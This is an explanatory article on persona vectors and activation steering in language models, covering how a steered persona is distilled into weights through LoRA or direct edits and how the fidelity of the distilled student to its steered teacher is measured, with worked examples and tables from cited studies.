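# Do distilled persona weights behave like the steered model they were trained to copy, and how can the gap be measured?

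## Persona vectors, steered teachers and distilled students

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Whether a chat model seems flattering, blunt or careful depends largely on its training, but developers can change its character afterwards. They can alter the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, which is called activation steering, or train the model further, which changes its permanent parameters, the weights. Persona distillation uses steering to give a model a character trait, then trains a second copy of the model to write the same way without steering. That copy may be a good replacement for the steered model, but it may also show the trait more weakly, lose some skill, or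 behave differently in ways nobody checked for.

### How a vector gives a model a trait

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds that update to the list. At any layer, the list is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights that appears throughout this literature, the list holds 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that an experimenter adds to the residual stream partway through the network. The later layers then process it as if an earlier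 layer had added it.

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and the blog post *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* reimplements it and describes the steps in detail. A strong language model is given a trait's name and a short description, and it writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message), 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a grading rubric. For the trait "evil", one prompt in a pair might tell the model to be manipulative and self-serving, and the other might tell it to be helpful. Half of the questions are used to compute the vector and half to test it.

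The model answers the first 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini in the original work, acts as judge and gives each answer a trait score from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. Answers that failed to follow their prompt have to go. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50; *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. What remains is a subtraction:

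v = (mean activation over answers with the trait) − (mean activation over answers without it)

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, specify that each answer contributes the average over its tokens, and that the calculation gives a separate vector for every layer. Anything else that differs systematically between the two sets of answers, such as their length or their willingness to comply, ends up in v. This is one reason to expect a persona vector to change more than its label suggests.

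The recipe does not work for every trait. Of the 53 traits Zeng and colleagues tried in Qwen3-8B, 28 were weak at first and grew under steering, 24 were already strong without it, and one resisted it. The other model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, so there were none to use in the subtraction, but a vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model worked.

### The steering equation and its costs

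With the vector in hand, steering is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token and one layer, h′ is what the next layer receives, and α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model as it was, and a negative α pushes against the trait. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note that Chen and colleagues, like most others in the field, use the same α at every token they steer. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a system prompt asking for sycophancy, by contrast, shifted the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at all at others.

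The experimenter also has to choose whether to steer the whole text, including the user's question, or only the response tokens. This choice greatly changes the effect of a given α. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down. In a small Gemma model, this was 3 with all tokens steered and 50 with only the output tokens steered; in a Llama model, it was 3 and 80. Outputs stopped at 32 tokens, so longer answers might well break down at lower strengths. Some methods also rescale the vector. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) multiplies it by the length of the current activation, so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation. A steering strength quoted without the layer, the tokens and the scaling therefore does not identify a particular steered model.

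Steering reduces general ability, by an amount that varies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which large steering strengths made open-ended text worse, while strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found a much larger drop. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector returned hallucination to its starting level, but it also cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's MMLU score. Their explanation is that, for the model, a newly taught fact is much like an invented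 one, since both lie outside what it originally learned.

The damage can also depend on the model. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models. Subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced coherence to 40%, while coherence stayed above 89% in the other five combinations of vector and model. The steered model that a student is trained to imitate may therefore already be damaged.

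### Moving the trait into the weights

Steering already works, so the reasons for putting a persona into the weights are mostly practical. Steering needs a hook, which is code that interrupts the model's computation at a chosen layer every time the model runs. Software for serving models to many users is fast partly because it blocks this kind of access. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, does not let users modify a model's internal states. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that even with a home-made hook, vLLM omits the steering when it recomputes activations it had cached. Ko and colleagues now offer a plug-in that steers models inside vLLM with only a small slowdown, which weakens the practical case. But a model with the persona in its weights can still run on any ordinary server without relying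 on a hook.

Distillation is the usual way to put a steered persona into a model's weights. It trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the original model with the steering vector applied, and the student starts as a copy of the original model without the vector. The teacher generates responses to a set of prompts. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its next-token probabilities on that text resemble the teacher's.

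"Resemble" needs a measure, and the common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For teacher probabilities P and student probabilities Q over the possible next tokens y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the teacher gives one token 90% and another 10%, while the student gives each 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping teacher and student gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In the original order, the divergence is large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher favours.

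*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares three ways to train the student. The simplest trains it to reproduce the teacher's text and ignores the rest of the teacher's probabilities. The second minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P). In the third, the student writes part of the training text and the teacher supplies the target probabilities. This addresses a weakness of the other two methods. A student trained only on its teacher's text must continue from its own text once deployed, and small early differences can lead it into passages unlike those it saw in training.

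Many experiments train only a small addition to the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, a rank of 8 means about 57,000 trainable numbers in place of 12.8 million. B starts at zero, so the student begins training as an exact copy of the original model. Afterwards the developer can add BA into W₀ for good, and the result runs exactly as fast as the original. (LoRA has a scaling constant that its users also call alpha. It has nothing to do with steering strength.)

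Preventative steering is easy to confuse with persona distillation, because both apply a persona vector during training and remove it afterwards. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for a bad trait to a model while training it on data that would otherwise give it that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the model should show less of the trait once the vector is removed. In persona distillation, the vector is applied only to the teacher, so the student's weights have to change to match the teacher's behavior. In Chen and Arditi's experiment with new facts, preventative steering brought hallucination down to its original level while accuracy on the facts stayed at 79%, compared with 37% for steering after training, and MMLU scores did not fall.

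### Fidelity and usefulness

A distilled student can be good because it behaves like its teacher (fidelity) or because it performs well, whatever the teacher would have done (usefulness). People who distil models to make them cheaper often care only about usefulness, and for years papers tended not to distinguish between the two.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured a student's fidelity to its teacher separately from its accuracy, mainly in image classifiers. They measured fidelity by how often teacher and student chose the same label, and by the KL divergence between their predictions. When a small network was trained on handwritten digits, a student with the same architecture could learn to agree with it more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network and a student with the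 same architecture agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with the most training data. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. A perfect copy would have repeated all the teacher's mistakes, so the student must have copied imperfectly. With more data, the student copied its teacher more closely and became less accurate.

Stanton and colleagues also noted that agreement alone can mislead. Two models that are right 95% and 75% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. They therefore trained another student in the same way on an unrelated teacher, and it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. The control student in persona distillation has a similar purpose. It is trained in the same way on the unsteered model's outputs, so it shows what distillation does without steering.

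Persona students will probably agree with their teachers more closely than the students trained on photographs did. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the low agreement on photographs to optimisation, which failed to find a good copy unless the student's initial weights were already fairly close to the teacher's. A persona student starts with its teacher's own weights and lacks only the vector. In language models too, however, agreeing with the teacher is different from doing well on a task. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found no dependable link between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well it did on mathematics. On one set of arithmetic problems, the students that agreed more did clearly worse.

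Suppose steering lowers a teacher's mathematics score by five points, but its student's score does not drop. The student is then more useful than the teacher but a less faithful copy of it. A company that only wants a cheerful assistant will be happy with this result. A company that ran its safety tests on the steered model and hopes the results also hold for the student has more reason to worry, because the student differs from its teacher in at least one respect and may differ in others.

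### Three comparisons and one fraction

A fidelity test compares the student with its steered teacher on trait expression, capability retention and off-target behaviour. The judge's trait score measures trait expression; Chen and Arditi, for instance, average it over ten answers to each of 20 questions. Capability retention is how much of the original model's performance remains on ordinary tasks, such as MMLU or school mathematics. Off-target behaviour is everything else that steering or distillation changes, and it is the hardest to test because nobody can list those changes in advance.

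A good capability score is weak evidence that a student behaves like its steered teacher. When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering with the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths for any one model and trait. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score was still 77.3 at the highest strength. Each setting had only one training run. The hallucination data had already weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may have been undoing that damage more than adding new caution. Either way, measuring only MMLU and the trait score would have missed the largest change in the model.

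For any of these measures, the recovered fraction expresses how much of the steering effect reached the student:

recovered fraction = (student − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered model)

In an invented example, the unsteered model has a trait score of 5 and the steered teacher 85, so steering added 80 points. The student scores 69 and the control student 9. The student's gain over its control is 60 points, so the recovered fraction is 60/80, or 0.75. Measuring the gain from the unsteered model instead would give 0.8, because it would count the four points that come from distillation itself as part of the persona.

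The recovered fraction compares averages, so it can't distinguish a teacher that alternates between scores of 0 and 100 from a student that always scores 50. It also becomes unstable when steering barely changes the score, because that change is the denominator. In Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues tested nine traits related to carrying out tasks. The model already showed all nine strongly, and steering added an average of 3.8 points. An error of two points in the student's score would therefore move the fraction by about 0.5.

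## Steering written directly into weights: what can be matched exactly

The gap between a student and its steered teacher may come partly from imperfect training and partly from the lack of any weight values that would have the same effect as the vector. For some kinds of steering, neither problem arises. A developer can calculate the right weights without training, and the edited model gives the same outputs as the steered one apart from rounding errors. This works for adding a persona vector only if the model has somewhere to store a constant and the steering applies to every token.

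### Removing or scaling a direction

A transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part ends in a matrix W that turns its internal activations z into an update Wz for the residual stream. Now take a direction d of length 1. The update's component along d is the number dᵀWz, and removing it means subtracting that much of d. Both operations are linear, so they merge with W:

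Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The developer computes the matrix in brackets once and stores it in place of W. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, also give a version with an adjustable strength a, which weakens the component (minus) or amplifies it (plus):

W′ = W ± a ddᵀW

Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), z is (1, 2), and d is (1, 0), so the component along d is the first number of the update. The original update is (4, 6), and removing the component leaves (0, 6). The edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), also gives (0, 6), and it would match the steered version for any other z. To increase the component by half, the developer changes the first row of W to (3, 1.5), and the update becomes (6, 6).

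In a full network, the developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Glass and colleagues list the token embedding, the attention output matrix and the final MLP matrix. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) adds the positional embedding, which only some architectures have. For the edited matrices to reproduce the steering, it must also remove the component at every layer and every token position, as in *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts. Removing the component only at layer 15 is a different intervention, because layers 1 to 14 can still use it, whereas editing their matrices would remove it there too.

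Unlike removing a component, amplifying it compounds when repeated. The edited matrices amplify each update once, as it enters the stream. A hook that amplified the component in the running total by 10% after each of 28 layers would multiply the earliest contribution by more than 14, so it would be a different kind of steering.

Amplification also can't create a trait that is absent from the activations. In the example, z = (−1, 2) gives the update (0, 6), and amplifying its first number changes nothing. With z = (−2, 1), the update is (−3, 3), and amplifying the first number by 50% gives (−4.5, 3), which is further from the trait. Adding a persona vector would move both updates towards the trait. Amplification and persona vectors may be more similar in practice than these cases suggest. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives that persona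 vectors act approximately as amplifiers of one direction, but the derivation assumes that trait scores respond linearly to small changes, and it covers only typical activations.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use scaling on purpose where others would add a vector. They measure how strongly each attention head and MLP neuron already pushes along a steering vector v, then edit its output matrix:

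ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is the direction of Wᵀv. The edit is therefore a multiple of v̂v̂ᵀW, so it scales what the component already writes along v. The number λ is positive for components that usually push towards the trait, negative for those that push against it, and zero for those only weakly linked to it. With performance on other tasks held equal, these edits beat the best steering method by 9.8% on truthfulness and by 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. Two of the steering methods in the comparison, both acting at a single layer, barely shortened the reasoning. The edited model may well be the better product, but it does not closely reproduce the steered model's behaviour.

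### Constant offsets need a bias

Persona steering adds αv whatever the activation is, and no matrix can do this for every input. To add (3, 0) to every update in the example, a matrix would have to give (3, 0) when z is (0, 0), but any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. Glass and colleagues conclude that weights cannot absorb a constant offset, which is true of weight matrices but not of bias terms, the constants that some layers add after multiplying by their matrices. With a bias of αv, the update becomes Wz + αv, and the residual stream and everything computed from it are the same as with the hook.

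The bias has to come at the very end of the block. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) contrasts a steering vector with a bias placed inside a block, where a further function f processes the bias before it reaches the stream. If f is nonlinear, the resulting shift varies with the input. In most models, no such function follows the MLP's final matrix. If the architecture normalises a block's output before adding it to the stream, the bias has to come after the normalisation.

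Researchers already train biases like this. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) adds one learned vector to a layer's output at every position, and *Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 such parameters while the rest of the model stays frozen. A developer could write αv into the same place without training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this would take 3,584 numbers for one layer. But the model has no bias at that point, so the developer would have to change the architecture slightly, and a standard server might not load the result.

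Ordinary LoRA training changes only matrices. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes the rank-one case, where the correction baᵀ adds a fixed direction b multiplied by aᵀz. This makes it a steering vector whose strength depends on the input z. In the example, with b = (3, 0) and a = (1, 0), the LoRA adds (3, 0) for z = (1, 2), which is exactly right. For z = (2, 2) it adds (6, 0), twice the right amount, and for z = (−1, 2) it adds (−3, 0), which steers against the trait.

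A real network doesn't produce every possible z, so a LoRA could still match the steering vector on the ones that occur. If the second number in z were always 2, then a = (0, ½) would make aᵀz equal 1 every time, and the LoRA would add exactly (3, 0). Language models tend to have a few large activations that vary little between inputs, so a LoRA that depends on one of them could add a nearly constant vector. Some LoRA students trained on a steered teacher's outputs appear to learn something like its vector. The argument about zero therefore rules out a perfect match on all conceivable inputs, but it doesn't measure the gap on real text.

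### Steering only the response

A bias acts on every token the model processes, including the system prompt and the user's question, so it can copy a teacher that steers all of them. If the teacher steers only its response, the bias won't match it, even with the same vector, layer and strength.

The difference arises because the model reuses its computations on the prompt when it generates a response. For each prompt token, each layer computes and caches a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they take from it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how the effect of steering one token at one layer spreads to later layers and later tokens. Response-only steering leaves the prompt's cached keys and values as they were in the original model, whereas a bias changes them in every layer above the steered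 one, and every response token reads the changed versions.

A derivation in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives an idea of how much this matters. The weights that a token's attention assigns to itself and the tokens before it, written wⱼ, add up to 1. If each of those tokens has a value uⱼ and the same vector s joins all of them, the token receives

Σ wⱼ(uⱼ + s) = Σ wⱼuⱼ + s

So attention adds the full s, as a constant. This derivation leaves out the normalisation before attention. If only response tokens carry s, attention adds s multiplied by the share of attention that falls on the response. For example, a token early in an answer might give 80% of its attention to the prompt and 20% to the response. Through attention, it would receive 0.2s under response-only steering and the full s with a bias. Steering also changes the keys, so in practice the attention weights shift too.

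The first word of the answer can differ as well. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the first response token from the last position of the prompt. If steering starts with the first response token, it doesn't affect the teacher's prediction of that token, but the bias does affect the prediction in a model that has it. An opening word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately" can determine much of the rest of the answer.

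These differences can be large enough to break a model. The small Gemma model mentioned earlier tolerated much stronger steering on its output alone than on all tokens. A strength of 20 would be well within its safe range for response-only steering but far outside it for a bias.

A server could reproduce response-only steering exactly by processing the prompt with the original weights and then switching to the model with the bias, but this is about as awkward as a hook. A trained LoRA could avoid the switch. Its effect depends on the activations, which is an advantage here because activations in a response differ from those in a prompt. The student could learn a weight change that acts strongly on the response and weakly on the prompt, although training is not guaranteed to find one.

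### When small changes are interchangeable

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, study an approximate kind of match. They compare a small change to an MLP's input with a small change to its weights. The MLP in most current models computes

W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here h is the input, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If steering shifts the input by Δh, the output changes by approximately

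W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices and leaves the input alone, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Both expressions are first-order, so they omit terms that depend on the square of the change, which are tiny when the change is small. The parts in square brackets agree when ΔW_g h equals W_g Δh and ΔW_u h equals W_u Δh. The extra term, (ΔW_d)m, comes from changing the MLP's last matrix and has no counterpart in the input-steering expression. Steering the MLP's output can supply this term. Adila and colleagues prefer to steer one step later, after the output is added to the residual stream, because the MLP accounts for only 40–70% of the size of the combined result.

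The equivalence fails when changes are large. Suppose a neuron passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and its input is −1. Its output and slope are both 0, so the first-order calculation predicts that shifting the input won't change the output. That is correct for a shift of 0.5, but a shift of 3 raises the output to 2. Persona steering often makes large changes. In Vitenko's rescaling, for example, the steering vector can be as long as the activation.

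Changing weights and steering also differ in a way that does not depend on size. Adila and colleagues simplify a block to x + W₂F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is a fixed set of nonlinear features. Changing W₂ can recombine the features but leaves x as it was, whereas steering the block's output acts on the sum and so cannot change x and F(x) separately. The steering in this argument is a trained adapter whose shift depends on the activation, which makes it more flexible than a persona vector. When Adila and colleagues trained constant vectors instead, average accuracy over six tasks fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. In a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the shortfall on one long-context task was 11.8 points. These accuracy scores measure usefulness rather than fidelity.

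In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) test the approximation directly by converting LoRA updates into constant vectors that act at every layer. They calculate how each layer's activations begin to shift as the LoRA's strength rises from zero, then average that shift over many prompts. Their LoRAs taught three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. A classifier checked how often each requested style appeared, alone or combined with the others.

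| Model | Styles shown with LoRA weights | Styles shown with the derived vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

In Mistral, analogies dropped from 77.5% to 0.3%. Two approximations could be responsible: ignoring the higher-order terms, and using one average shift for all prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove upper bounds on both errors, and the bound on the first grows with the square of the steering strength. The results do not show how much of the drop each approximation caused.

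Fitting the vectors to the target model's outputs can work much better, at least in image generators. Meral and colleagues started with image models that reinforcement learning had improved, and fitted constant vectors to make the original model's outputs match the improved model's. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, but could change between stages of generating an image. Across six models, the fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. Averaging the difference in activations, which is close to the usual recipe for a persona vector, recovered 12.2% to 79.0%. In the model trained to draw legible text, averaging recovered 21.5% and fitting recovered 94.4%.

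For these updates, a constant vector and a change to the weights had nearly the same effect on the reward. Different images can still get the same reward, and a chat model may behave differently from an image generator. But the result weakens the idea that weight changes must work in a complicated, input-dependent way.

### Further training after an edit

Developers often train a model again after changing its character, and an exact copy of the steering may not keep its effect after that training. Glass and colleagues tested this in five open models of 3 to 14 billion weights, using an edit that amplifies brevity. They computed a direction from prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. Amplifying every layer at a = 1 had produced degenerate text, so they searched for strengths at each layer that shortened answers while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.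 They then asked 300 questions that invite long explanations, added an instruction to be very brief, and counted the tokens in the answers. The edit reduced the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

They then trained all the weights of the edited models further, using two separate methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce 262,144 example answers from a general instruction dataset. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for writing answers that a separate model scored highly. The average length was 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after reinforcement learning.

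Their measure of how much of the effect survives is called preservation:

preservation = (original length − length after further training) / (original length − edited length)

A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, 0 means answers returned to their original length, and values above 1 mean answers became shorter than the edit had made them.

| Model | Original length | Edited length | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation | After reinforcement learning | Preservation |
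|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen3-14B seems to have lost most of it, but its answers were short from the start. The edit shortened them by only 13.7 tokens, so the 9.7 tokens that came back are a large share of a small effect.

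The same problem affects the average. The mean of the five preservation values after supervised fine-tuning is 0.73, but calculating preservation from the average lengths gives (107.8 − 68.6) / (107.8 − 60.7), or 0.83. The mean of the ratios weights every model equally, while the ratio of the means gives more weight to models in which the edit removed more tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, with a preservation of 1.18, accounts for 36% of the second result, and Qwen3-14B for 6%. Both figures are correct, but they differ by ten points, so a paper that reports one without saying which could mislead readers.

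Preservation resembles the recovered fraction but is calculated without a control. Glass and colleagues did run a control for reinforcement learning, in which the same training shortened the unedited models' answers to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models' answers were 36.5 tokens shorter than that, or 0.77 of the original effect, compared with a mean preservation of 1.03. They report no brevity control for supervised fine-tuning, so SOLAR's long answers might mean that training overcame the edit, or that this training makes SOLAR wordier with or without the edit.

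To find out whether further training had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues used a second metric, the vector recovery ratio. It takes the size of dᵀW, the part of a matrix that writes along the steering direction, and measures how far that size has moved back towards its original value:

ρ = (‖dᵀW after training‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖) / (‖dᵀW original‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖)

In the two-dimensional example, dᵀW is the first row of W, which the amplification changed from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5). If training then moved it to (2.9, 1.45), ρ would be 0.1, because training would have undone a tenth of the edit. But ρ compares only lengths, so if training moved the row to (1.5, 3), which is as long as (3, 1.5), ρ would be zero even though the row had changed a great deal. Glass and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the training update pointed directly against the edit.

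Both measures show that training left the edits almost untouched. Across the brevity edit and a second, safety-related one, ρ averaged 0.4%; for brevity alone it was 0.04% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.01% after reinforcement learning. The part of the update that pointed against the edit cancelled 0.09% of it on average and at most 0.79%. Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, but those changes were nearly perpendicular to the original pattern and so did not restore it. The safety-related edit lost much more of its effect under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning.

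SOLAR's answers returned to full length while the edit stayed in its weights. Glass and colleagues did not trace how this happened. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for a related case, in which a projection removes a direction from the residual stream and training continues. Layers before the projection still have the information, and training pushes them to write it along directions the projection doesn't affect. Layers after the projection can write along the removed direction again. A brevity edit amplifies a direction instead of removing one, so the argument applies only by analogy, but it shows how a network can compensate for a change without reversing it.

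Finding the edit still in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the model still behaves as intended. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. Where a hook is available, they prefer ordinary steering, because a developer can compute a fresh vector for the newly trained model. They trained every weight, which they consider the harshest case. They expect an edit to survive at least as well under LoRA, but did not test this.

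## A persona distilled into Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank adapters

*Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a weekend project that Darshan Makwana published as a blog post in December 2025, is the most direct attempt so far to train a steered persona into a model's weights. It compares four students with their steered teacher on one trait, "evil", in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training method is sound and reusable, but the published scores are too flawed to show how well the students matched the teacher.

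### The teacher and its students

Makwana first looked for a steering setting that made the model reliably evil without garbling its answers. A judge scored both the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. At layer 16, raising the steering strength from 0 to 3 raised the trait score from 0 to 97.9 but lowered coherence from 98.9 to 78.2. At a strength of 2, both scores were 93.9. Layer 16 also had the highest trait score of the six layers tested at that strength, while layer 4 scored 23.5 and layer 24 scored 67.9. The teacher is therefore the model steered at layer 16 with a strength of 2. Its steering vector acts only on response tokens, so a bias term could not copy it exactly.

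The teacher then answered the 20 questions used to compute the vector, in at most 256 tokens per answer. Three students trained on these answers with LoRA, at ranks 8, 16 and 32, and a fourth trained with full fine-tuning. Training ran for 500 steps with a batch size of eight, so a student with 500 different answers would see each one eight times. For the test, every model answered each of the other 20 questions ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers.

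### Deriving the loss

Call the prompt x, a whole response y, the steered teacher P and the student Q. The aim is to minimise the KL divergence between their distributions over whole responses:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

This is the earlier formula for single tokens, except that the sum now runs over every possible response. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it:

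P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. With y₍<ᵢ₎ for the response tokens before yᵢ, the divergence becomes

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y|x) Σᵢ [log P(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log Q(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

There are far too many possible responses to add up. But a sum weighted by P(y|x) is just an average over the responses the teacher writes, so it is enough to let the teacher write N of them and take the plain average:

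KL(P‖Q) ≈ (1/N) Σ_y Σᵢ [log P(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log Q(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎)], with y now running over the N samples

The weight P(y|x) no longer appears because likely responses already occur more often among the samples. Makwana's last formula also uses samples but keeps the weight, so it counts each response's probability twice.

In the earlier example (90% and 10% for the teacher, 50% each for the student), ten typical samples contain the first answer nine times and the second once. The plain average of their log ratios is 0.37, which is the true divergence. Weighting each sample again by the teacher's probability gives 0.46 instead. The student that minimises this double-weighted loss gives the first answer 98.8% of the time instead of 90%, so it exaggerates the teacher's preference. The loss also almost vanishes for long responses, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one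 half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

None of this affected the training, because the code computes something else. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the full divergence between the two next-token distributions:

Lᵢ = Σ_v P(v|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) log [P(v|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) / Q(v|x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

The formula needs the weight because v runs over the whole vocabulary. The code averages Lᵢ over all response tokens in the batch. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that summing over the vocabulary at each step gives the same result on average as using only the sampled tokens, with no more variance. In the example, a single sampled token contributes either 0.59 or −1.61, while the sum over both tokens is always 0.37.

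Some details still affect what the student learns. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives nearly the same loss for a teacher that sees extra text in its prompt, but it averages within each response before averaging across responses. Makwana's code averages over all tokens in the batch together, so in a batch of two, a response of 200 tokens counts four times as much as one of 50. The code also samples with a cutoff that excludes roughly the least likely 5% of next tokens, so the training text leaves out some of the teacher's rarer wording.

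The teacher also has to process each finished response again to supply its probabilities, with the vector active at every response token in that pass too. The published code fragments do not include this step. If the vector were missing during this pass, the teacher and student would start out identical, so the loss would be zero and the student would learn nothing.

### The reported scores

| Model | Trait score | Coherence | Recovered fraction |
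|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.0 | 98.9 | 0 |
| Steered teacher | 93.9 | 93.9 | 1 |
| Student, LoRA rank 8 | 72.3 | 94.6 | 0.77 |
| Student, LoRA rank 16 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 0.90 |
| Student, LoRA rank 32 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 0.95 |
| Student, all weights trained | 91.2 | 92.6 | 0.97 |

The recovered fractions in the table are calculated from the post's trait scores, since the post doesn't report any. There was no control student, so the unsteered model takes its place. Because that model scored zero, each fraction is the student's score divided by the teacher's. At face value, a rank-32 student acquires nearly all of the trait, and training every weight adds little. The student with all weights trained also lost more coherence than the teacher (6.4 points against 5.0) while showing slightly less of the trait.

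Makwana also varied the number of training answers. The trait score was 45.7 with 50 answers, 62.3 with 100, 76.8 with 200, 84.6 with 500 and 86.9 with 1,000, while coherence fell from 95.4 to 93.7. The row for 500 answers matches the rank-16 row in the main comparison exactly, so this series presumably used rank 16. Makwana concludes that returns diminish after about 500 answers and that the vector captures a fairly simple change in behaviour.

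### Why the scores are unreliable

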